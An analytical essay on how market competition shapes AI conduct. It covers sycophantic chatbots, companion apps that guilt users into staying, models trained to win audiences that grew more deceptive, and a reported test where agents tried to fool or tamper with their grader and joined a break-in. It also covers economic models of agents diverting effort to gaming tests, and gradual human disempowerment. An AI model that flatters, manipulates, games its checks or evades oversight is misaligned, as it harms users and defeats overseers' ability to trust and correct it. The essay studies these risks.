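Competition could spread bad conduct without changing anybody's values. The economist Andrei Shleifer made this argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), using child labour as one example. If some factories hire children at low wages and cut their prices, a factory owner who objects has to follow them or lose business. Lower prices also reduce the owner's income, so she is willing to give up less money to act on her conscience. Shleifer applied similar reasoning to bribery and to companies that manipulate their reported earnings.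 But he thought competition might improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money will pay more to avoid doing wrong.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The Morality of Markets*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They showed that, for firms that remain profitable, intense competition does not crowd out ethical conduct by owners who care about its consequences. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Let a stand for how well a firm behaves. Good conduct costs the firm k(a) per customer, customers will pay b(a) extra for it, and the owner values it at m(a) for its own sake. If the firm improves its conduct and raises its price by exactly b(a), its customers are as satisfied as before and stay. The owner should therefore choose the conduct that makes

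b(a) + m(a) − k(a)

as large as possible. Rivals can take her customers or force her to lower her price, but nothing in that expression depends on how many rivals she has.

Suppose a safety check costs a chatbot company $3 per customer. Customers will pay $2 more for a checked chatbot, so the check lowers the owner's profit by $1 per customer. She keeps it because she would give up as much as $1.50 per customer for the sake of her conscience. She makes the same choice whether her profit without the check would be $5 per customer or new rivals have pushed it down to $1.20. But if they push it down to 60 cents, she loses 40 cents on every customer with the check, and has to drop it or close.

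A non-profit that already spends nearly everything it earns on high standards would reach this point sooner. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore make an exception for non-profits and highly ethical suppliers, because intense competition may lower their standards. They suggest that such organizations may need protection.

The disagreement with Shleifer is largely about m(a). The simplified version assumes the owner values a clear conscience equally however poor she becomes, whereas Shleifer expects her to spend less on it as her income falls. For a large AI company, Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic when money is short. The result also doesn't establish whether conduct is good to begin with. If customers cannot see the safety check, b(a) is zero, and the value the owner places on her conscience must outweigh the check's entire cost, whether she has one rival or fifty.

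*Incentives and Ethics*, an earlier paper by Tirole and Dewatripont, found, however, that when suppliers cannot freely set their prices, unethical conduct becomes more likely as competition increases and as the fee rises. For example, a patient with a cold might demand antibiotics from a doctor who receives a set fee per visit. The drugs will not help the patient and will make bacteria more resistant. But a doctor who refuses cannot make up for it by charging less, so the patient may go elsewhere, which is easier when there are more doctors nearby.

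Tirole and Dewatripont list apps among the markets with constrained fees, and a free chatbot seems to fit well. A company whose chatbot gives people unwelcome but honest answers cannot win them back with a discount, because the price is already zero, so it has to compete on how much people enjoy the conversation.

### AI models trained to win

*Moloch's Bargain* directly tests how competition for an audience affects AI. Batu El and James Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's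 reasons for choosing. El and Zou did not reward lying, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

The table shows results for the second method. Gains are in percentage points above 50%, the share of contests a trained model would win if it were no better than the original. The last two columns give the share of messages that a separate AI judge flagged as misleading (in sales) or as disinformation (in the other tasks).

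| Task and model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The deceptions were often minor. A trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all the measures, misconduct rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure.

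The increases sound more alarming as percentages than as rates. Llama's 14% rise in misleading pitches amounts to about three more per thousand. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen, under the other training method. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26%, so the conclusion still holds. Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in success, and Llama's social media posts won more approval while spreading less disinformation.

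Real people, shown pairs of product descriptions, also preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases. But no customer in this experiment received the watch case and found out what it was made of, so there were no refunds, bad reviews or lawsuits. The results therefore seem most relevant to AI that makes claims its audience will never check, which include most claims in politics and on social media.

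### Flattery and engagement in commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots flatter their users, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or hurting someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again, so a company can profit from flattery that harms its users and the people they quarrel with.

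Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to prolong the conversation, for instance by making users feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such tactics led to up to 14 times as much conversation after the goodbye, much of it out of curiosity or anger. One of the six apps, Flourish, which is meant to improve wellbeing, did not use these tactics, so companies evidently have a choice about using them.

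The long-term effects of heavy use are less clear. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, working with OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much time to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

Complaints can work quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it began praising almost anything, including some users' decisions to stop taking their medication. People mocked it online, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI said it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another part of the training that held flattery in check. Before the release, some of its testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but trials with ordinary users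 had gone well and the company trusted those.

Four months later, OpenAI drew the opposite complaint when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many people missed the older model's warmth, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer.

Customers clearly have power over AI companies, then, and they use it to get what they like. This protects them well from flattery crude enough to annoy them, but poorly from flattery they enjoy, which participants in Cheng and colleagues' study could easily mistake for good advice. A company's incentives also depend on how it earns money. Customers who pay a flat subscription cost more to serve the longer they talk, whereas advertising revenue tends to grow with use. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early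 2026 and promised that the ads would not influence its answers.

### Paying for benefit, or giving up growth

If ratings and time spent are bad measures of benefit, companies could be paid based on a better one. Edelman and colleagues propose AI-enabled intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for how much they improved customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A fitness company would earn more when its members stayed healthy, instead of profiting from people who pay and never come. An AI assistant company could have a similar contract covering thousands of users. Bargaining as a group would reduce the supplier's market power, and the intermediary could afford to investigate quality that no single customer can see.

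The main difficulty is measurement. The easiest way to find out whether an assistant has helped people is to ask them, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they will rate a flattering assistant more highly. Asking them a year later, or asking their families, would be slower and more intrusive, and companies would try to influence those answers too. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open problems, along with who should bear the risk when results are uncertain. A tutoring company that earns money only when pupils improve may turn away those who most need help. The proposal looks most promising where success can be tested independently, as with a language exam, and least promising for friendship, where the temptation to exploit people is probably greatest.

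O'Neill and colleagues would replace the pursuit of growth with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They take economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as their guide, a diagram whose inner edge marks the least people need and whose outer edge marks the most the planet can bear. They favour caps on data centres' energy use, because greater efficiency alone often leads people to use more energy. They also suggest turning the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or creating an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

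Caps and taxes would deal directly with environmental externalities, and collective ownership might weaken the incentive to race. But companies pursue profit, whatever goal the nation adopts. Even in an economy that had stopped growing, a companion app could make money by taking customers from its rivals, and making users feel guilty when they say goodbye would still be a good way to keep them. Most of the change would therefore have to come from the specific rules rather than the national goal, and a country that capped data centres on its own might find that companies built them elsewhere.

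## Whether prices can discipline AI that runs a firm

So far, AI systems have mostly done what the firms running them wanted. But an AI agent doing a firm's work may pursue another goal as well as the owner's goal of profit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

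An owner who can control such an agent will do so. Pinter asks whether market prices would restrain the agent even if the owner could not.

### What diversion costs the agent

Pinter imagines many small, identical firms. Each gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without writing the software that customers need. The owner knows what the agent is like but cannot control how it uses the capacity. After the agent divides the capacity, the owner hires workers at the going wage.

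The agent chooses b to maximise

J = m(X)·Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit from the useful capacity, A − b, once the owner has hired the most profitable number of workers. f(b) is the agent's "proxy score", its reward for the unauthorised task, which rises with b but by less and less. X is total diversion across all firms. Diversion can cause a disaster that hits every firm at once. It happens with probability q(X), and everyone then keeps only a fraction ρ of their income. A firm can therefore expect to keep this share of its profit:

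m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρ·q(X).

If the disaster has a 20% chance of happening and would halve incomes, m is 0.9. The agent cares about profit, perhaps because profit pays for its computing capacity. But the disaster does not reduce the agent's proxy score, since the agent has already passed its test.

Moving a little capacity from useful work to the unauthorised task costs the agent m(X)·Π′(a) per unit and gains it f′(b), where the dash means the rate of change. One firm is too small to affect X, so the agent treats m as fixed. It diverts capacity until the cost equals the gain:

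m(X)·Π′(A − b) = f′(b).

Pinter uses the score f(b) = ψ·log(1 + b/b₀), so f′(b) = ψ/(b₀ + b). The parameter ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score, and b₀ determines how slowly the gain from further diversion shrinks. If ψ is small enough, even the first unit of diversion is not worth the lost profit, so an agent can have a bad aim and never act on it.

A small economy shows how wages matter. Let output be the square root of the product of labour and useful AI capacity, with one unit of each available, and let f(b) = 0.2 log(1 + b/0.1). If no agent diverts anything, the wage is 0.50, and another unit of useful capacity adds 0.50 to profit. With no risk of disaster, m is 1. At that wage, the agents divert capacity until 0.2/(0.1 + b) = 0.50, which gives b = 0.30.

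Firms now have less useful AI for people to work with, and they want only 70% of the workers. Competition for jobs pushes the wage down, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable. When everyone has a job again, the agent's condition is

0.2/(0.1 + b) = 1/(2√(1 − b)),

and b is about 0.25.

| Situation | Wage | Diversion | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
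| Agents divert, wage stays put | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Agents divert, wage adjusts | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Same, but firms expect to keep 70% of profit | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Pinter calls this restraint price discipline. In this example it reduces diversion by less than a fifth, and it works by cutting workers' pay by 13%. Contracts and minimum wages often slow the fall in real wages, so the restraint could take years to take effect. It also requires the agent's objective to include profit. An agent that pursued only its proxy score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

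### When diversion encourages more diversion

In the last row of the table, a disaster that would halve incomes has a 60% chance of happening, which lowers m to 0.7. Useful work then earns the agent less, but cheating on tests earns it as much as before, so diversion rises to 0.36. This increase more than cancels the effect of the lower wage.

Diversion also makes the disaster more likely. Suppose the disaster would halve incomes and its probability is 1 − e^(−X), where X is diversion. At the earlier diversion of 0.247, the probability is 22% and m is 0.89. Agents who expect this divert 0.281. That raises the probability again, so they divert 0.285, and diversion settles at about 0.286.

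Pinter measures this feedback by Γ, the further diversion that each extra unit of diversion causes by raising the risk, after wages have adjusted. If Γ is 0.5, the feedback doubles any initial increase. If Γ is above 1, a small rise in expected diversion causes a larger rise in actual diversion, and the same economy can have several equilibria.

In one of Pinter's examples, agents could end up diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on what everybody expects. Useful work is attractive when everybody expects little diversion, because profits then look safe, but if they expect a lot, profits look worthless and agents might as well pursue their scores. The middle outcome is fragile because a small error in expectations leads away from it. The example is extreme, since the disaster destroys 99% of output and has a probability of about 14% even in the best equilibrium. Still, it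 means two economies with identical AI could fare very differently.

### Too much AI, or too little

If agents waste part of any capacity they receive, owners have a reason to buy less of it, but Pinter finds that they may still buy too much. Suppose one firm in the small economy, with no risk of disaster, raises its capacity from 1 to 1.1. The firm is too small to affect the wage, so its agent still diverts 0.247 and all the new capacity goes to useful work. If every firm does the same, they compete for the same workers and the wage rises from 0.434 to 0.457. Useful AI becomes less profitable, diversion rises to 0.265, and about 18% of the new capacity is wasted.

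Each owner also ignores the extra risk of disaster that the firm's agent imposes on everyone else (an externality). Pinter proves that when agents divert some capacity and Γ is below 1, people are better off if all firms cut their AI capacity slightly together. In his example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, but the best amount is about 0.86.

The conclusion can reverse when there are two industries. In Pinter's example, people use software together with devices, and software agents divert 61% of their capacity while device agents divert 0.25%. More AI in the device industry means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Writing useful software then pays better, so the software agents do more of it. An extra unit of capacity for software raises total diversion by 0.63 units, but an extra unit for devices lowers it by 0.02. People would therefore gain if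 device makers bought a little more AI than the market leads them to.

The reversal depends on software and devices being hard to substitute for each other. If buyers switch easily enough, the price of software rises too little to offset the higher wages that software firms must also pay. With Pinter's numbers, the reversal disappears once a 1% change in relative prices shifts relative purchases by 3.5% or more.

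Governments might want to tax AI capacity for these reasons, but they would need to know which industry to tax. In the example, a small charge on software makers' capacity raises welfare, while the same charge on device makers' capacity lowers it. A single charge on both industries is safer. It raised welfare in all 27 versions Pinter tried, although these varied only the weights that agents gave to their scores.

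### Why more checking may not be enough

Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. Suppose checks in the small economy reduce ψ from 0.2 to 0.15. If one firm introduces them, its agent's diversion falls from 0.247 to 0.160. If every firm does, useful work expands, firms compete for workers, the wage rises to 0.455, and diversion falls only to 0.173. Each owner gets less from the checks than expected, and Pinter finds that, without a common risk, firms would buy slightly too many of them.

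A shared risk makes checks more valuable, because less diversion protects everyone, but this may or may not outweigh the wage effect. Pinter's result is firmer for firms that move some of their spending from AI capacity to checks. Useful output barely changes at first, agents divert less and the risk falls. The model therefore gives more support to slowing purchases of computing power to pay for better tests than to demanding more tests alone.

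Many firms may also rent their agents from the same few suppliers. If one AI system controlled the agents of many firms, it would take into account that diversion lowers the wages those firms pay, which makes diversion cheaper, but also that diversion endangers all of their profits. Pinter finds that either effect can be larger, so concentration in the AI industry could increase or reduce diversion.

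Pinter found that diversion fell when AI could do more of the work, even though price discipline works through wages. Reducing the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55%, while keeping AI capacity fixed, cut diversion from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. Wages fell by 11% and output rose by 5%. The wage effect weakened, but useful AI became more profitable because it could do more kinds of work. If firms responded by installing more AI, diversion could rise again.

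### Numbers supplied by language models

Nobody has measured how much weight agents give to proxy scores, so Pinter asked four language models for estimates, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model gave three assessments of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

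Pinter put their central estimates into the model. Agents diverted between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%. All twelve cases had only one equilibrium. Common risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These results are only mildly reassuring. Diversion is low largely because the language models' estimates of it were low, and Pinter chose other important values himself. The twelve answers are also far from independent, since they came from four models that probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk. The models' pessimistic answers were much worse. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied implied that the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%, and Pinter could build a case with three equilibria from the range that one response gave as possible. Even a 1.3% annual risk, if it stayed constant, would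 become a risk of about one in eight over a decade.

### When AI systems reproduce

Pinter holds the agent's aims fixed. But if AI systems can copy themselves, the aims that lead to the most copies will spread, whether or not they suit customers.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine is programmed to use its first h units of output for copies of itself and the rest for consumer goods. The efficient program has h = 1, so each machine replaces itself once. People control the machines' electricity but cannot edit their programs.

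If buyers can read a machine's program perfectly, the market can stop machines that copy themselves too much from spreading. Their price falls, firms stop giving them enough electricity, and they die out. If buyers can't read the program at all, these machines get the same electricity as the others and take over.

Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers see a slightly inaccurate record of how many copies a machine has made, the only stable equilibrium is one where machines make only machines and people get nothing. This holds however small the errors are. Suppose the record can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1% too many copies might be caught only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever that happens, its line grows by about 0.5% per generation. A machine that makes 2% too many copies is caught about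 2% of the time, and its line slowly shrinks. Halving the excess halves the advantage but makes detection four times less likely, so machines that make only slightly too many copies survive.

The proof depends on large errors becoming smoothly rarer as they approach the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1% too many copies would be exposed 5% of the time, and buyers could eliminate its line. Ely and Szentes also leave out the usual remedy for faulty software, reinstalling a trusted original. The complete collapse therefore seems unlikely. The warning about small deviations is more persuasive, because a test designed to find serious misconduct could easily miss them.

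In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes no human control and asks whether AI agents could police one another. Some agents grow barley and others grow hops. They must trade to make beer, and then choose how much to give to people and how much to spend on acquiring farms. Generous agents expand more slowly, which lets selfish ones replace them. But generous agents can refuse to trade with selfish ones, because each agent follows a short written constitution that its trading partners can read.

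Suppose the generous agents give away half their beer and trade only with each other. If a share u of farms is selfish, a generous farm grows in proportion to 0.5(1 − u) and a selfish one in proportion to u, so the generous farms win as long as fewer than a third of farms are selfish. But constitutions keep changing at random, and eventually the selfish share passes a third by chance. Selfish farms are much harder to dislodge than generous ones, because the generous share must then pass two thirds. With ten farms and rare changes, the generous farms would be in charge only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

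Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" agents, which share and enforce the rules when they have a large majority and otherwise behave selfishly to survive. He tested a milder version, along with three simpler constitutions, on 100 farms that a language model ran for 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
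| Share half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse selfish partners | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined under every constitution. The agents revised their rules after each round, and advice about growth and seeds gradually displaced the duty to share. The speed of the decline means little, because Chassang replaced 40% of farms per round to save money. The ranking is more informative, although it comes from only ten runs of each version.

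The pragmatic rule resembles the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway, but agents following the rule return to sharing when enough others do. That makes it closer to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries sign. Chassang notes that the rule cannot work if a few integrated producers do everything, because it depends on agents needing each other's trade. It also requires constitutions that others can see and trust. A company can publish its AI's principles, but outsiders will find it hard to check that the AI applies them to each decision.

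Lo and Zhao are more hopeful about selection, at least while AI depends on people. Copies of one AI system share software and data centres, so a single failure can disable many of them, and people decide which to restore. Suppose a selfish line of AI doubles in a normal year, but in one year in five a failure hits and people restore only a tenth of it. It grows by about 10% a year in the long run. A helpful line grows by only 80% in a normal year, but people restore half of it after a failure, so it averages 39% a year and selection favours it. If the selfish line learns to restore half of itself without people, its average growth rises to 52% and selection favours the selfish line instead.

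People also have to reward the right systems. Judging them takes effort, and anyone who leaves it to others still benefits, so too few people may do it. Lo and Zhao find that harsh penalties can backfire when the judging is poor, because AI systems may gain more by appearing to comply than by complying. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

### When nobody can check the work

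*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human checking will be the scarce resource. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of having AI do a task, but a person still has to check whether the AI did it properly. In the paper's formula, the cost of checking is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for mistakes to show, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer may see an error in seconds, while an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Experience speeds up checking, but an expert who works twice as fast and charges three times the wage raises the cost of checking by 50%.

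In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI work counts as productive only if it is checked. A firm with 10 units of human work and 100 units of AI work, of which it can check 30%, has a useful total of 40. If AI work grows tenfold but the firm can check only 5% of it, the useful total rises to 60, while unchecked work rises from 70 units to 950. Firms may deploy the unchecked work anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people get less and less of what they wanted.

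They also expect experts to become scarcer, because AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from, and senior staff help train AI on what they know. Their alternative, an "Augmented Economy", requires checking to grow along with AI, through better monitoring and training for people and through laws that make firms pay for the harm their agents cause.

Treating all unchecked work as worthless is too pessimistic, since people use plenty of software they have never inspected. AI can also do some of the checking. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the AI they check. That is a fair worry where the answer is a matter of judgement, but it matters much less where a simple program can confirm the result, as with a formal mathematical proof.

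### Why the models disagree

Pinter's price discipline relies on customers paying only for useful work, so that diversion costs the firm money. In the Hollow Economy, customers mistake bad work for good, which is another case of contract failure. An agent that writes a convincing but worthless report then earns the firm as much as one that does the research, so profit gives no reason to do better. Prices should therefore be much better at restraining an AI that delivers parcels than one that gives medical advice or audits accounts.

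The selection models depend on AI systems controlling their own reproduction. For now, developers mostly decide which systems to copy. Chassang acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face attack do not appear to have copied themselves, although they spread ideas and goals through a shared message board. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an AI model already on sale has fixed aims, but less reasonable to assume this over several generations of models, because developers retrain their systems and customers' preferences influence the result. OpenAI found this when users' ratings made GPT-4o more flattering.

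Slow changes in an AI's aims could have sudden effects. In Pinter's example with three equilibria, the low-diversion outcome disappears if the weight on the proxy score rises by about 18%, from 0.023 to just over 0.027. The high-diversion outcome remains possible until the weight falls below about 0.017. Pinter does not model how an economy would move between them. But if the economy stayed in the high-diversion outcome for as long as that outcome existed, returning the weight to 0.023 would not restore the low-diversion outcome.

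## What changes when the economy needs fewer people

Customers can discipline firms only if they have money to spend, and most of them get it from wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people today largely because it can't run without them. If firms stopped needing people's work, they argue, the economy could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did roughly what its operator asked.

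### How people steer an economy

People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, by boycotting a company, going on strike, turning down a job in an industry they dislike or giving money to a cause. But most of their influence is less deliberate. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so firms mostly make what households will buy, and households can buy it mainly because firms need their work. Even a factory owner who cares nothing for his workers wants them healthy enough to turn up. Implicit alignment is this tendency of institutions to serve human interests because they need people as workers, customers or citizens. Kulveit and colleagues consider it more important than deliberate choices, and easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

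Much of this influence depends on wages. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and someone who lives on a wage can't spend or give much after losing it. If AI does the same work for less, the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks too. A person using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, but AI systems can increasingly make that decision as well.

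Wages may be a poor early sign that the economy will need fewer people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While many tasks still need people, cheap AI makes each worker more productive. Once few such tasks remain, everyone competes for them, which drives wages down.

Past evidence suggests that firms do not replace workers so readily. Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains that the effect on the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) depends on how strongly firms react to relative prices. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, they spend about 9% more on equipment for each dollar of wages, and the labour share falls. If they use only 5% more, they spend about 5% less per dollar of wages,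 and the labour share rises. Most estimates resemble the second case. But they come from machines that needed people to run them, whereas an AI system that can do a whole job is more like an extra worker. The estimates are therefore better evidence that change will be slow than that it won't happen, though they remain a good reason to expect slow change.

### Handing over the decisions

Firms may also let AI decide what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest. A retailer whose managers check every order will lose business to one whose software orders faster and nearly as well. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but not for software. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which gives firms another reason to automate. People could lose control without anyone intending it, because each of these choices makes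 sense to the person making it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. If output grew from $100 to $1,000 while the amount people controlled grew from $90 to $200, they would have more than twice as much, but their share would have fallen from 90% to 20%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI firms might bid up the price of land and energy, for example. A family whose income doubled from $50,000 to $100,000 couldn't cover its food, rent and heating if their cost rose from $20,000 to $110,000, even if films and software were almost free.

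Governments could limit delegation to AI by law, for example by requiring a person to approve important decisions or forbidding AI systems to own assets. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to avoid it. A bank could technically comply with a human-approval law by having one employee sign 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Countries with strict rules might also fall behind countries without them.

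This seems too pessimistic about law in general. Airlines must put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, and they comply even though pilots are expensive and software does much of the flying. But regulators can count pilots easily, and they can ground an aircraft. It is much harder to tell whether a manager has thought about a decision or just signed it.

### A battery company without people

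Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes technology will improve human life, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company serves all of these wants while seeking profit.

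Alexander then imagines replacing the company's people in stages, starting with an algorithm that replaces the inventor. The batteries may improve, and everyone else still gets what they wanted, but the company has lost someone who might have refused to hide a fire risk. Replacing the workers with robots is a much larger loss, because the company no longer supports their families, and they may no longer be able to afford the cars its customers sell. When software replaces the chief executive, the company no longer makes an executive rich and serves only its shareholders and the drivers.

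An investment fund run by an algorithm then buys the shares. If people put their savings into the fund, the company still pays for their retirement, and the main thing they lose is their say in how it is run. Finally, the company stops selling to carmakers and makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials. If the trucks carry lithium for the mother's next car, she is still the final customer. The company stops serving people only if the materials go into more trucks, mines and robots, for firms that use them to make still more.

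Alexander doubts that this could happen except by accident. He reasons that the first companies sold things to people and later ones sold things to those companies, so each company should exist to meet some human demand. For the same reason, he thinks people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". But he can imagine a closed loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade forever, even if no one else wanted steel. However, they would also need land, ore and electricity, and unless they already owned these, they would have to sell something that outsiders wanted.

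Small errors could also add up along a supply chain. If each of a hundred suppliers kept 99% of what its own customer wanted, only 37% of what the first customer wanted would remain at the far end. In practice, customers correct much of this, because a truck maker won't buy a battery that doesn't fit. Alexander's real example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny delays in market prices. He could not say whose needs this served, but the profits would go to human traders, so it looks more like an expensive contest between people than an economy without them.

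### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI and power, challenges the claim that people who lose their wages will also lose their influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that somebody will own the data centres and robots. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from everything they produce goes to those owners, who are people and can have AI advisers invest it for them. An AI system without property can't buy anything for itself, so firms have no reason to make things for it. Davidson expects that even if AI systems could earn wages, competition would push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computing power they run on. Governments could tax anything above that.

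Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that people may struggle to own the right assets. An index fund, which buys a little of every large listed company, works less well when new companies quickly replace old ones. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost ground to entrepreneurs. A co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Other commenters replied that such legal restrictions would keep out most AI systems too. The likely winners would then be people with access to the best investments.

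The richest tenth of US households already hold nearly three quarters of the country's wealth, while the bottom half hold about 2%, according to November remarks by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). If wages vanished and nothing else changed, households would still own the economy, but the bottom half would own almost none of it.

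Legal ownership may also be worth less than it seems. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend it. One commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they had learned from such examples. The history therefore supports Kulveit's claim that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not the claim that owners would give up that power without resisting.

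An AI system might create demand without owning property. Pinter's agents own nothing, yet they divert their firms' computing capacity to their own tasks. Similarly, an AI manager could buy far more chips than the business needed and record them as an investment. Whether this happens depends more on how well the owners can tell what their AI is doing than on property law.

Davidson accepts that this could matter if AI is somewhat misaligned. In the best version of the argument he could construct, competition forces people to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and spend more than 99% of resources on worthless aims. He finds this coherent but unlikely. He guesses that if technical alignment is solved, everybody losing power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

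Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, and a company's AI to serve the company, and he thinks the people nominally in charge often serve the institution too. Davidson asks why those people would not notice and change the AI's goals. He seems to have the stronger argument for a few powerful people who can talk to each other and get honest advice. His argument is much less reassuring for everyone else, whose loss of influence he largely accepts.

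### Whether the state would share the proceeds

If a few people owned the machines, governments could tax those owners and share out the money. Raising enough money would not be the main difficulty. Suppose wages are half of national income, and AI doubles national income while eliminating wages. A 25% tax on all income would then raise as much as the country's total wages today.

It is unclear whether governments would keep supporting their citizens. They now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and Kulveit and colleagues believe this is a large part of why they provide schools and extend political rights. A government that got most of its money from AI companies would need its citizens less, and they would depend on it more. Governments of "rentier states", the political science term for countries that live on oil or similar income, often answer less to citizens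 because they don't rely on taxing them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares the usual replies to a shell game, because each one relies on a different system to solve the problem. When people hear that workers may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When they hear that the state may lose interest in its citizens, they point to democratic culture, and if culture is at risk, they hope for an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three safeguards have depended on people being needed, so they could weaken together.

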